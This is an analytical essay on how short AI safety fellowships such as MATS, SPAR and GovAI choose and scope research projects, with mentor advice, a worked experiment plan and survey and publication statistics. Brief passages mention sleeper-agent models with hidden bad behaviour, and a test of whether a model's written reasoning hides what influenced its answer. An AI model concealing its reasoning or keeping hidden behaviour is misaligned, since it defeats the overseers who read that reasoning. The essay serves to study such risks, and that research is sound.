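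Some mentors leave even more to the fellow. MATS's *Founding and Field Building* includes a stream on institutions for a world with very advanced AI. Its fellows can propose projects and have to drive them, with high-level steering from the mentor. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, fellows at the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy do a range of projects that they decide on with their mentor, and have about as much freedom as a new grantmaker there.

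Governance fellows often have even more freedom. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* offers three months on a project of the fellow's choice. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, fellows who do something other than traditional research, such as organizing an event or writing policy memos, spend their first two weeks working out which projects would be most valuable.

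In some programs, fellows start thinking about a topic before they have a mentor. *My reflections on doing a research fellowship* is a first-hand account by a fellow who found that three or four suitable mentors were unavailable and met their eventual mentor only near the start of the term. The mentor suggested papers to read while the fellow looked for specific sub-questions. The account describes the first three weeks as largely orientation, which would be a third of a nine-week term. Fellows at Pivotal now apply directly to a mentor, and a research manager helps them with scoping every week.

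### Ways of finding a project

The quickest method is for the mentor to list questions from their own research. The fellow picks one, tries to get a first result, and narrows the question with the mentor's help. Nanda's suggestions in *MATS Applications* include several about a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. One is whether researchers can detect anything interesting inside the model while it reasons, and another is whether they can make it backtrack or be more creative. Nanda also names a small model to study and two sets of test questions, and warns that the questions may be too easy.

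A list of project ideas spares fellows from coming up with a good one themselves, which Nanda considers one of the slowest research skills to learn. He tells beginners to "cheat" by getting a problem from a mentor or extending an existing paper. Lists may also draw newcomers to subjects that someone has already divided into small projects. *What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals* argues that mechanistic interpretability became popular partly because Nanda and others had published so many concrete project ideas. Newcomers interested in deceptive AI systems or in testing what models can do had no comparable list.

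Fellows who work from a mentor's list also inherit the mentor's mistakes. In earlier rounds, Nanda was mostly interested in projects on sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. By September 2025 he was calling incremental work on them a fad, including papers he had been involved in. A fellow who finished one of those projects on time may still have worked on the wrong problem, even if its size suited the term.

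Other mentors let fellows try several projects before committing to one, as in the trial week of the stream run by Anthropic researchers. Whoever pitched a project there becomes its main mentor and makes the key decisions. Anthropic uses a similar method in its own four-month fellowship, where mentors pitch ideas and fellows choose and shape them, aiming for a public output such as a paper. In a week, a fellow can learn whether an experiment runs and whether they enjoy the work, but much less about whether the results will matter. A trial week therefore probably favours projects that produce something interesting within days.

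A fellow can also take on part of a project already running. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is looking for a systematic way to explain what neural networks compute. Its mentors and fellows choose projects together, based on the center's goals and the fellow's preferences. Most fellows work on several projects, and they spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. This suits large problems because the center will still be working on them when the fellow leaves. But the fellow may find it harder to show an employer what they achieved, because their part may make little sense on its own.

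Finally, some fellows deliberately change direction often. Nanda recommends that beginners spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, and then work in sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, they should review it and move on to something else unless the project is going really well. Someone who worked in these sprints for a whole ten-week term would decide five to ten times whether to continue, and so get a lot of practice at a decision that most researchers make rarely.

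Changing direction during a fellowship can mean fewer finished papers. The number of fellows who considered their publication record an obstacle to their career rose during the summer of 2023 but fell the following winter. Rocket and colleagues suggest that the winter fellows focused more deliberately on publishable projects "instead of pivoting repeatedly or working on unpublishable work", and say this matches what they saw. However, they infer this from a survey about careers and did not count how often fellows changed direction.

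Fellows can change direction without running any experiments. *How (not) to choose a research project* describes how Garrett, Chu and Johannes spent their first week in Wentworth's MATS stream choosing a project. They decided to look for a general way to turn intuitive concepts into exact mathematical ones. They planned to start with concepts such as roundness, or whether a piece of cloth is in a pile, and hoped the method would later work for agency and for corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it. After some reading and a conversation with another researcher, they concluded that the project "sucked" and started again. Roundness was a poor proxy problem, and they found this out before spending most of the term on it.

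### What experienced researchers advise

Perez has supervised many fellows at MATS and a similar program called Astra. In *How I select alignment research projects*, a 2024 interview with Henry Sleight and Mikita Balesni, he describes two ways of choosing a project. A researcher can work top-down, starting with a problem and looking for an approach, or bottom-up, following a technique or result that looks promising and working out later what it is good for. Perez uses both, often within one project, and thinks alignment researchers underrate the bottom-up approach.

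In his bottom-up method, he starts with about a day of experiments. He then writes a short document covering the results, the motivation and why the work is relevant, and asks colleagues whether he should continue. For a new project, he recommends writing two pages on the problem, a possible solution and the planned experiments. The most useful comment at that stage is often that the project wouldn't be very important even if it succeeded completely.

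Perez considers it a warning sign if an experiment takes more than a day, because the researcher can't start it in the evening and have the result the next morning. Waiting more than a week for a result is worse, and so is needing a month of preparation before the first experiment. He allows exceptions for outstanding ideas, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, now the standard method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. That method may have taken OpenAI's staff many months to get working, so a MATS fellow following these standards would have had to turn it down.

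He also advises junior researchers to work on one project at a time, since every project takes a fixed amount of time for reading, meetings and learning the code. He guesses that a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project contributes close to nothing, while one who spends 30 hours contributes about ten useful hours. If he is right, fellows would lose much of their useful time by running an ambitious project and a safe one side by side. He suggests discussing alternatives with other people instead, then pausing the main project for a week to test one if it looks much better. Knowing the alternatives also helps people leave a project that is making some progress, but too slowly.

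Dane Sherburn, a former MATS fellow, uses eleven heuristics to compare projects:

- whether there is a believable story in which the project reduces the risk of catastrophe;
- whether the question fits into a few sentences;
- whether any plausible result would change his mind;
- whether his mentor could give meaningful guidance;
- how soon he would get feedback, ideally within the first day or week;
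- how efficiently he could run experiments;
- whether he could get the data, models and money;
- how much the project excites him;
- whether it fits the time he is willing to give it;
- whether it could do harm by making AI more capable;
- how easily he could leave it.

Sherburn lists importance first but gives the heuristics no weights, and more than half of them are about practicality. A fellow who simply counted favourable answers would usually end up with a small project, while one who treated importance as a requirement might choose a larger one.

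Governance fellows can rarely run an experiment overnight, so their advisers recommend getting quick reactions from people. One researcher who supervised fellows at ERA told them to identify who would use their work and to send a one- or two-page outline to about ten people early on. He suggested that undecided fellows spend roughly two weeks on shallow reviews of several topics and the remaining six on their favourite. He also warned that junior researchers tend to overestimate how feasible broad questions are. He didn't think every fellow needed a legible output, since several months spent becoming less confused about a subject can be valuable. He passed on a senior colleague's advice that fellows think about research they could imagine doing for years, instead of about summer projects.

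Some future fellows learn these habits before they apply. *Week 8*, the last session of a course run by MAIA, a student group at MIT, teaches participants to choose experiments that yield a lot of information and to design fast experimental loops. Its recommended reading includes Perez and Nanda. The course also covers how to judge whether a problem is important and neglected.

### Early results against importance

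A commenter on Perez's interview objected strongly to his method, which they summarized as starting with whatever seems quick and easy and paying attention to what other people talk about. They expected this to produce publications reliably but have almost no impact, because somebody else would probably have done similar work anyway. If a newcomer can get a promising result in a day, so can many other people, so an easy project suits a fellowship but reduces the difference the fellow makes.

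Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. He also thought the disagreement was partly about what holds the field back. He believed that hardly anyone is carrying out some promising research agendas, and that a fast worker could double the amount of good work on one of them. He agreed that his approach is wrong if the field mostly lacks good ideas.

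How much quick experiments help in choosing a project probably varies between subjects. Perez says they help less when the uncertainty isn't about facts. For example, his colleagues planned to deliberately build a model with a dangerous flaw in order to study it. They couldn't determine by experiment which flaw would be most worth demonstrating, so Evan Hubinger took a week to think about it. That was partly how they arrived at "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behaviour that survives safety training. Perez also says bottom-up research will probably work less well for junior researchers unless a mentor supplies a good general direction.

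In a fellowship, the mentor often supplies the project's direction. The interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy tells applicants to his MATS stream that working fast is highly important, and that he finds it easier to steer projects than to teach someone to work fast from scratch. With this division of work, the fellow can follow quick results without judging what the field needs, but only if the mentor's direction is good. The commenter's objection would then apply mainly to the mentor's choice of agenda, which a fellow has little chance of correcting in ten weeks.

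Nanda takes a position between the two, wanting fast feedback on something reasonably close to the target problem. He suggests that a beginner doing exploratory work try another approach after two hours without learning anything, and that a more advanced researcher seriously consider a different project after two days. But he no longer recommends research on toy networks trained on simple mathematical tasks, including the kind he used to do. Experiments on them are quick, but he thinks the networks are too artificial for deeper findings to carry over to real models.

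### A broad question cut to ten weeks

As a hypothetical example, suppose a fellow wants to know whether a language model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. This matters because people who oversee AI systems often read that reasoning for signs of trouble. Nobody could answer the question for every model and task in ten weeks, and in most cases nobody knows how the model reached its answer.

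The fellow therefore starts with an influence they control, adding a hint towards a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a professor favours option C. If the model then chooses C much more often, the hint is responsible, and the fellow can check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Researchers have done tests like this before, so the fellow also asks whether the model mentions the hint more often when it can't solve the problem without written reasoning. If it does, people could trust the reasoning more on difficult tasks.

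Let b be the share of runs in which the model chooses C without the hint, h the share with it, and m the share of the hinted C answers whose reasoning gives the hint as a reason. Then:

Share of hinted C answers with an unmentioned influence ≥ (h − b) / h − m

If a model answers C 10% of the time without the hint and 70% of the time with it, at least 0.60 / 0.70 = 86% of the C answers given with the hint depended on it. If 40% of those C answers mention the hint, then in at least 86% − 40% = 46% of them the hint changed the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it.

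With 300 questions, each run 20 times with the hint and 20 times without it, the fellow needs 12,000 runs. If each run is 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and a rented machine produces 1,000 tokens a second, the runs take just under seven hours, so the experiment passes Perez's overnight test.

| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Try the hint on 50 questions, look for earlier work, send a two-page outline to the mentor and about ten others, agree on a backup project |
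| 2 | Try three other wordings of the hint, then apply the stopping rule on Friday |
| 3 | Write down a prediction, and sort 300 questions by whether the model can answer them without written reasoning |
| 4 | Have two people mark the same 100 responses for mentions of the hint, and test an automatic marker against them |
| 5 | Do the full runs on one model, submit the research plan |
| 6 | Try to break the result with irrelevant hints, and read randomly chosen responses in full |
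| 7 | Repeat the experiment on a second model if the result has survived |
| 8 | Write a complete draft without starting new experiments |
| 9 | Collect comments and run the one extra check that readers most want |
| 10 | Present the work, release the data and code |

The fellow drops the project at the end of week two if no wording of the hint changes the model's usual answer on at least 10 of the 50 trial questions. At that rate, the full set would provide about 60 usable questions across the two kinds of problem, enough to detect only a large difference between them. Stopping then leaves eight weeks for the backup project.

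If the two markers in week four often disagree about whether a response mentions the hint, the main comparison will be of little use. The fellow can then fall back on publishing the marked responses and explaining where the markers disagreed, which would save the next researcher some time. If the comparison works but shows no difference, the fellow reports that, along with how often the model mentioned the hint overall.

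The abstract should include a sentence on what the result would not show, such as "We planted the hints ourselves, so our results do not show whether a model's reasoning is accurate when nobody knows what influenced its answer."

Most of these cuts narrow the scope without changing the target problem. If the fellow studies one model and one type of question, someone else can later extend the work to others. The planted hint is more doubtful, because a model may treat a remark in the question differently from a habit it picked up in training, which makes the hint a proxy. With an extension, the fellow could look for naturally occurring influences while still working on the same problem.

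### What coding agents change

In the constructed plan, a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software) could probably build the experiment in a day or two, leaving time to test more models and more kinds of hint. The agent would do little to speed up the comments from ten busy people, and the fellow would still have to read enough responses to understand what the model was doing.

Perez describes an early example of how much automation can change a project. He was testing language models for undesirable tendencies, such as a stated desire for power, and hired a company whose workers wrote the test examples. Each round took about a week. He then spent a weekend getting a language model to write the examples, and by the end of it he had a set of working tests. The method eventually produced hundreds of tests, so he could ask the same question about far more kinds of behaviour.

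Nanda reported in 2025 that his fellows had become strikingly better within about six months, and he attributed a good part of the improvement to better language models. In September 2025, he considered coding agents tempting but bad for learning, and recommended that researchers rewrite key experiments by hand before publishing if a model had written most of the code. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then.

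As code becomes easier to produce, computing budgets may limit more projects. According to *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, MATS budgeted $1,000 of computing per fellow per week in the winter 2026 cohort and doubled this for the next cohort to encourage more ambitious projects. The retrospective's writer and a teammate had asked for an extra $3,000. A few fellows who trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, spent more than $40,000 over three months, compared with a standard budget of about $12,000.

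None of these accounts compares the questions that fellows chose before and after they had coding agents. Faster coding should help most with projects that are large because they need a lot of software. A fellow could instead use the time saved to finish two small projects, and one who needs papers for a job application has a good reason to do so.

### What mentors hoped for

Mentors give up research time to supervise fellows. In the winter of 2023-24, 74% of mentors who answered a survey by Rocket and colleagues said mentoring took time from the same projects they pursued outside MATS. The other 26% said they would have spent some of that time on projects they had no time for during the program. Almost all (95%) said taking on another fellow would have slowed their own projects. The program had about twenty mentors, so each one accounts for about five percentage points.

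A mentor can recover some of the time spent mentoring if the fellow's project advances the mentor's own agenda, which is a good reason to assign part of that agenda. MATS asked mentors what they had hoped to gain and what they gained. The answers mostly matched, but far fewer mentors said the program had helped advance their particular agenda than had hoped it would. MATS attributed this mainly to first-time mentors hoping for more than was possible in ten weeks. That is plausible, since 16 of the 23 mentors it lists were new.

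Some of the disappointment may have had other causes. Many fellows helped choose their projects and may have picked ones that mattered less to the mentor, and research can take longer than a term to prove useful. When MATS asked about the biggest impact of mentoring, one mentor named a line of research that had begun two cohorts earlier. Another thought the direct research output had mattered less than the experience of mentoring, though they mentioned unusual circumstances. Adrià Garriga-Alonso was more positive, and said the program had allowed progress on ideas that seemed important but that there had been no time to pursue.

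If MATS is right, mentors learn from their first cohort how little fits into ten weeks. They could then give the next fellows smaller questions, or keep the questions large and expect only part of an answer. The survey doesn't show which they did. Asking returning mentors would be worthwhile, because giving fellows smaller questions in response would make projects shrink with every cohort.

The published advice has a similar gap. Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows and Perez with many others, and both can cite successful projects that began with quick experiments. A mentor who assigned a very hard question and saw no results after ten weeks has much less reason to write a guide. Fellows also seldom describe the projects they decided against. Garrett and colleagues did, but they wrote after only three weeks, too early to know whether their new idea was better than their first.

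## What surveys and output counts show

MATS surveys its fellows, asks mentors to rate them, follows up with alumni and counts their papers. The results are reasonably good evidence of whether people value the program and publish afterwards. They are only indirect evidence of whether a short term leads fellows to choose small problems, because the published answers don't include what fellows would have worked on with more time.

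### How fellows rated themselves

MATS's fullest reports on the main term cover summer 2023, with 60 fellows and 15 mentors, and the following winter, with 63 fellows. At the end of the summer, MATS asked fellows how much the program had improved two of their research skills. On a scale from 1 (no change) to 10 (a large improvement), they gave an average of 6.9 for adjusting their research direction and 5.9 for developing a theory of change. MATS had not asked about either skill at the start, so fellows had to judge their progress from memory.

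The winter fellows rated themselves at both the start and the end. For research taste, a 5 meant a fellow could tell when they were stuck but not necessarily find a better direction, and an 8 meant they could usually find and pursue good directions alone. Rocket and colleagues report an average gain of 1.35 points, a little under half the gap between those two levels. Fellows gained 1.25 points on theory of change and 1.53 on technical skill. The largest gain, 1.93, was in knowledge of other organizations' research, which fellows can pick up from colleagues without doing any research.

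A taught course can produce larger gains. ARENA, which teaches technical skills for AI safety, asked participants in its 5.0 program to rate their confidence before and after. The average rose from 3.4 to 6.1 out of 10 for mechanistic interpretability and from 3.9 to 7.5 for evaluating language models. The scales differ, so this doesn't show that ARENA teaches better. People can also tell more easily that they have learned to run an evaluation than that they have become better at choosing problems. In ten weeks, a fellow sees the results of only a few such choices.

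People can rate themselves lower because they have learned something. Some winter fellows scored themselves lower at the end, and Rocket and colleagues suggest they may have realized how little they had understood before. Wentworth's Alice might well have rated her research taste lower once she understood her problem.

A few written comments from summer 2023 relate more directly to scope. One fellow had become more realistic about research agendas, after perhaps starting with ones that were "too grand". Another believed more strongly that safety research still had a lot of low-hanging fruit. MATS published both comments as examples of what fellows had learned about research taste. The comments could also mean that fellows were losing interest in hard problems, although a newcomer loses little by giving up a plan they had no way to start.

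### What mentors predicted

Halfway through the winter term, MATS asked mentors what each fellow could probably achieve within a year "if they wanted to". Mentors said that 43 of the 56 fellows they assessed (77%) could probably publish a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and nine could found a new safety research organization.

A fellow who decided to do something else would not prove the mentors wrong, because they were judging ability. Later evidence on how well they judged it is mixed. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, from the same unsigned 2026 set of analyses as the comparison of research plan scores, lists 51 fellows under that cohort. By May 2026, more than two years after the term, 33 of them (65%) had at least one publication of any kind. In MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter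 of 2025, seven of the ten respondents from the cohort reported a paper at a top conference. But responding was voluntary, and according to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to respond.

The forecasts may also reflect mentors' overall impression of a fellow, which seems to shape their other ratings. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single underlying factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in mentors' scores from the next four cohorts. A mentor who thought well of a fellow might therefore have overestimated their chances of publishing.

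### Publication record as an obstacle

At the start and end of both terms, MATS asked fellows what stood between them and a successful career in AI safety. The share who named their publication record rose to 75% during summer 2023. It fell during the following winter, but at the end of that term it was still the most common answer, named by more than 60% of fellows.

According to MATS, the winter fellows stuck more closely to publishable projects and changed direction less. This explanation fits two very different accounts of what they did.

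In the first case, the winter fellows were simply better disciplined. Suppose a fellow wants to know whether language models hide their intentions. A summer fellow might have started three experiments, dropped each after two weeks, and had nothing to write up. A winter fellow might have stuck with one experiment and finished with a modest result about the same question, which would be an improvement by almost any standard.

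In the second account, the winter fellow realizes in week two that studying hidden intentions is unlikely to produce a paper, and instead decides to measure how often a model contradicts itself. That project is publishable and needs few changes of direction because little about it is uncertain. This fellow would also finish the term less worried about their publication record.

Both accounts predict the same survey answers. Telling them apart would require comparing the questions fellows started with to the ones they answered, or checking whether the projects people dropped in summer were more ambitious than the ones they kept in winter.

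The difference could also have more ordinary explanations. The winter term was two weeks longer, which helps with finishing a draft. The winter cohort also had slightly more people with a PhD or working towards one, 28% compared with 23%. Chance could explain part of the difference too. If we treat each cohort as a random sample of about 60 people, we should expect their final figures to differ by eight or nine percentage points by chance alone, and the actual difference was less than 15. The number naming software engineering experience also rose in summer and fell in winter, which Rocket and colleagues say chance could easily explain.

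In the summer answers, fellows who named their publication record at the start but not at the end tended to credit more of the program's value to their mentor, while those who reported the most progress on theories of change tended to credit less. Mentors may mostly help fellows finish a project, while fellows learn to think about why it matters from workshops, coaches and each other. However, these are correlations among at most 60 people, and fellows with a publishable project may have received more of their mentor's attention.

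After both terms, most fellows still thought their publication record was holding them back, which gave them a reason to choose something publishable next. For project scope, the number of fellows who named this obstacle may matter more than whether that number rose or fell.

### What alumni reported

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. Of those alumni, 72 people (46%) replied, and 68% of them had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common publication was a post on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers share their work, and 45% had written one. A forum post can be a serious piece of research or a few days' notes, so the 68% covers work of very different sizes.

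Because the response rate was low, the share of all alumni who have published could be anywhere from 31%, if none of those who didn't respond had published, to 85%, if all of them had. The true figure is probably below 68%, since people with something to report are more likely to fill in a form about their careers.

MATS also asked alumni what would have happened without the program, and 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have existed. Another 10% said MATS had brought it forward by more than six months, and 8% said the program had made the work much better. Alumni can only guess at this, and the 78% includes those who said only "possibly".

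A few thought the program had drawbacks. One said that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk had taken quite a bit of time away from research. Another thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, which had harder technical problems than the faster-paced work at MATS.

Alumni's plans varied widely in ambition. One had about ten project ideas and meant to start with quick, tractable ones, especially those that connected with other people's work. They didn't want to write something up that would get some upvotes and then be forgotten. Another was still working on a very large problem after the short fellowship. They were trying to find out how to break neural networks into meaningful parts, the first of many steps that would lead through a theory of agents to alignment. MATS published only a selection of these answers, so they don't show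 how common either attitude is.

The 2025 survey had 123 respondents, and the analysis gives results by cohort for 106 of them. Of those 106, about 64% had published something since MATS and 33% had a paper at a top conference. People who had more time to publish were much more likely to have done so. Among those whose latest cohort was summer 2025, 12 of 33 had published, compared with 56 of 73 from earlier cohorts.

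Respondents could also say how MATS had contributed to their careers. They most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). According to the analysis, alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, but this is true only if the last three answers are added together. Either way, looking good to employers is a large part of what fellows get from the program.

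### 630 researchers and 215 papers

MATS also publishes running totals. The first column below comes from its January 2026 announcement for the summer cohort, and the second from an August announcement launching a longer residency. The last three rows are approximate because they are calculated from the totals, which are all lower bounds.

| | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers supported | 500+ | 630+ |
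| Papers they co-authored | 160+ | 215+ |
| Citations | 7,800+ | 17,000+ |
| Papers per researcher | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Citations per paper | 49 | 79 |
| Citations per researcher | 16 | 27 |

In MATS's publication tracker, 203 of the 295 fellows listed under the fifth to eighth cohorts (69%) had at least one paper. The ratio of one paper for every three people seems low by comparison, and low for a program whose mentors thought most fellows could reach a top conference. Co-authorship probably explains much of the gap, because a paper written by four fellows adds only one to the total number of papers but counts for all four in the tracker. The August total of researchers also includes people who had just finished and had had little time to publish.

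The average number of citations is misleading because a few papers receive so many. In January, MATS reported an h-index of 40 for its fellows' work, meaning that 40 papers had at least 40 citations each and the other 120 or so had no more than 40. The mean was 49, so at least three-quarters of the papers were below average. Impact may be equally concentrated among fellows. In the comments on the summer 2023 report, one MATS staff member found it plausible that the top one to five fellows were responsible for most of the impact, but said this was hard to evaluate until three to twelve months after the program.

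Citations more than doubled between the two announcements, while papers rose by about a third. If the 55 new papers had earned all 9,200 extra citations, they would have averaged about 167 each within months of appearing. Older papers must have earned most of the increase, unless MATS changed how it counts. Either way, the rise in citations per researcher is very weak evidence about the 2026 fellows.

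The tracker shows that these figures depend strongly on time. Each row below includes fellows who went on to an extension, and anyone in several cohorts appears only under the latest.

| Cohort | Fellows listed | With at least one paper | Mean citations per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth, winter 2023-24 | 51 | 65% | 44 |
| Sixth, summer 2024 | 75 | 76% | 35 |
| Seventh, winter 2024-25 | 73 | 77% | 16 |
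| Eighth, summer 2025 | 96 | 59% | 7 |
| Ninth, winter 2026 | 87 | 14% | 2 |

MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* attributes the apparent decline largely to recent fellows having had less time to publish. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth, which doesn't suggest that the later fellows were much worse.

The ninth cohort's count comes closest to measuring a main term on its own, because analysts made it a few months after the term ended. Only 12 of the 87 fellows had a paper by then. Some papers finished during the term may not have appeared yet, but most of the output MATS reports evidently comes out later, often after much more work. The totals therefore reflect several years of work and are a poor guide to what fits into ten weeks.

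Output counts also partly reflect whom MATS admits. The analysts used information from fellows' applications to predict who would later publish. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, the predictions ranked the one who published higher 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The analysts tested the predictions on the same small groups they had used to build them, so these figures overstate the method's accuracy. For the two most recent cohorts, the best single predictor was reviewers' score of an applicant's existing publication record. People who had published before MATS might well have published again without it.

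### Evaluations of other programs

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, commissioned by the camp's organizers and published in January 2024, tries to estimate how many participants became safety researchers who otherwise would not have. Arb looked up the publications of 101 people from three online camps and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety afterwards but not before. Of those 21, eight had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field.

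Only 24 past participants, about a tenth of the total, replied to a survey, and four of them considered the camp pivotal in getting them into alignment research. The final estimate was that 5% to 10% of participants become researchers because of the camp, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

When Arb Research counted publications, it left out participants' camp projects and any work that followed from them. This makes sense for a study of recruitment, particularly as the projects were small. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an essay based on interviews with participants and mentors, puts a team's project at about a hundred hours of work. But leaving out the projects also means the evaluation cannot show whether they addressed important questions. The researchers declined to judge the quality of any research because they thought the value of safety work was too hard to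 assess.

The evaluation was not fully independent. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, disclose that Arb's directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp, and that they invited the organizers to comment before publication. A sympathetic commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* said that the evaluation mostly consisted of asking alumni what they thought of the camp and finding that they often really liked it. This criticism is a little unfair, since Arb also looked up publications, but it applies to most of what programs publish about themselves.

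SPAR makes a stronger claim about output with less evidence. In *Research program for AI risks*, it tells prospective participants that most projects lead to published papers or preprints, but gives no count. In December 2025, SPAR presented more than 90 projects, each developed over three months, so "most" would mean at least 46 papers or preprints from that round. SPAR also said that ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, had accepted earlier projects, but not how many.

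If SPAR is right, its part-time participants publish at a much higher rate than the ninth MATS cohort had reached a few months after a full-time term. SPAR participants may choose smaller projects, or keep working long after the three months end. SPAR could help settle this by publishing the original question, the result and the completion date for every project.

### Missing comparisons

None of these evaluations compares fellows with similar people who did not take part. In medicine, *A matched cohort examination of publication rates among clinical subspecialty fellows* (Ehlers, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) made this kind of comparison for a research training program, measuring how long fellows in the program and matched peers outside it took to reach a fifteenth publication. Matching cannot remove every difference, because people who seek out research training may already be keener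 on research.

MATS could measure its effect better by using its waiting list. For summer 2026, it made about 120 offers and waitlisted about 63 more applicants. Those who never got a place would be a good comparison for the fellows whom mentors had ranked just above them. With 63 people in each group, MATS could probably detect a difference between publication rates of 70% and 50%, but it would need to combine several cohorts to detect a difference of ten points. Some people on the list would also join other fellowships, so the comparison would understate MATS's effect.

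Even a perfect comparison of publication rates could favour less valuable projects. In the earlier worked example, suppose everyone can get an extension. The clean project then has a 95% chance of being finished and the hard project 50%, so fellows who all chose clean projects would publish almost twice as much as fellows who all chose hard ones. But the hard result is worth three times as much as the clean one, so the hard project has an expected value of 1.50 and the clean project 0.95.

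A fellow with no paper may have wasted the term, or may have shown in three weeks that a popular idea doesn't work. An evaluator cannot tell which without a record of what the fellow dropped. Counts of abandoned projects would help, especially if they included the date and reason for each decision.

MATS could also have two reviewers read each research plan alongside the finished work and judge whether the fellow had answered the original question, narrowed it or replaced it with a proxy. It already uses double-blind review of fellows' milestones to decide on extensions. If each reviewer spent an hour per project, 90 projects would take 180 hours. Because the plan is due midway, MATS would also need to ask fellows in the first week what they would work on if they had two years.

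## Which subjects the projects cover

If a short term draws fellows towards work with quick feedback, such work should make up an unusually large share of their projects. Two subjects that suit this well are mechanistic interpretability and evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. A fellow can begin either on an existing model and may see a first result within days, while someone working on a mathematical theory of agency might wait months to learn whether an idea is any good.

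MATS has reported how common these subjects were in two early cohorts. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports that a third of that summer's final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. The figures come from the closing talks, which left out some fellows' work, and some projects counted under more than one heading. The two subjects together could therefore cover between 33% of the projects, if every interpretability project also involved evaluations or demonstrations, and 53%, if none did.

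The following winter, Rocket and colleagues found that 52% of presentations featured interpretability. MATS thought this was too much and planned to make interpretability less dominant, support mentors in AI governance, and set up an advisory board to help select mentors. The winter term was two weeks longer than the summer one, so if time pressure were the main influence, quick work should have become slightly less common. The figures don't show whether it did, because the winter figure covers all interpretability and the summer figure covers only mechanistic interpretability.

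A project's subject is also a rough guide to how quickly it gives feedback, and an even less reliable guide to whether it addresses the target problem. Mechanistic interpretability includes both a two-day look at one model's chain of thought and the Alignment Research Center's long search for a systematic way to explain neural networks. Evaluations often address the target problem directly, even when they run quickly. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a model can break into a computer network can test it on that task.

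### Garg's count of four programs

*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published by Pranjal Garg on 2 December 2026, is a more recent count of the projects that programs offer. Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labelled each with research themes. After months of applying for short research jobs in AI safety and reading mentors' pages, Garg had come to see each project as a senior researcher's bet, and wanted to know where the field as a whole was betting when it trained newcomers.

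Counts like this depend heavily on what is treated as one entry. A SPAR entry is a single project, while a MATS stream can contain many. In the winter of 2023-24, Nanda was one of 23 MATS mentors (4%) but supervised 10 of the 63 fellows (16%), so counting streams would have understated how much interpretability MATS fellows were doing.

Subject tags cause a similar problem, because most projects touch on several themes. SPAR gave its spring 2026 projects its own subject tags. One project, on detecting signs of deception inside a model before it acts, had tags for alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. If 100 projects have 250 tags between them, and 50 have the interpretability tag, then interpretability is a theme in half the projects but accounts for only a fifth of the tags.

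Some entries also give little detail for classifying a project. In one of Pivotal Research's lists, one mentor's entry is "Mechanistic Interpretability", which could mean almost any project in that subject. Another mentor's entry describes a type of experiment, running control evaluations in more complicated settings.

A list of offered projects is an even weaker guide to what fellows finish. Some projects attract no suitable applicants, and others change direction in the second week. Where fellows propose their own projects, the list may show only their mentor's general interests. Offered and finished projects probably differ least at AI Safety Camp, where participants join a project that already has a plan, and more at MATS, where many fellows settle on a question after they arrive.

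Researchers could measure this gap for MATS by labeling the summer 2025 stream descriptions and posters with the same subject categories and seeing which subjects shrank. According to MATS (2025), all 98 fellows contributed to a poster session at the end of that summer, and MATS put the posters online. If theory made up 15% of the places offered and 5% of the posters, for instance, that would suggest fellows move away from it once they start work.

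Garg's count cannot show whether short terms cause the mix of subjects, because all four programs are short. Even if all four offered mostly quick empirical projects, year-long programs might too.

### The argument over the summer 2023 projects

Commenters on the MATS report argued about the shares for summer 2023. One thought the shares partly confirmed a worry about "Goodharting", which means pursuing a measure of success so hard that it stops tracking what it was meant to measure. This commenter thought MATS was focusing too much on projects with clear feedback and legible results, at the expense of more speculative and neglected research.

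Ryan Kidd of MATS expected most of the program's projects to be in prosaic alignment, because that was its main focus. Prosaic alignment tries to make AI systems safe on the assumption that they will be built much as they are today. Kidd also argued that projects that frequently "touch reality" often have the highest expected value for reducing catastrophic risk. MATS supported speculative work mainly as a hedge and in case it led to a new way of thinking about the problem.

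Kidd added that the summer cohort had included many emerging or neglected subjects. These included agent foundations (the mathematical study of what it means to be an agent), activation engineering (steering a model by changing its internal activity as it runs), risks from interactions between several AI systems, the theory that language models work as simulators, and "cyborgism" (researchers working closely with language models to extend their own thinking). Kidd did not say how many fellows worked on each, so the list doesn't show how much of the cohort's work was on these subjects.

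Someone else asked what shares the critic would expect without Goodharting, since a third and a fifth did not seem very high for such valuable work. The critic was unsure but suggested about half those numbers or less, especially for evaluations and demonstrations. That would reduce the combined share from at most 53% to at most 27%. The discussion also covered whether an ideal program would put more than half its projects into these two subjects, but neither side explained how to work out the right figure.

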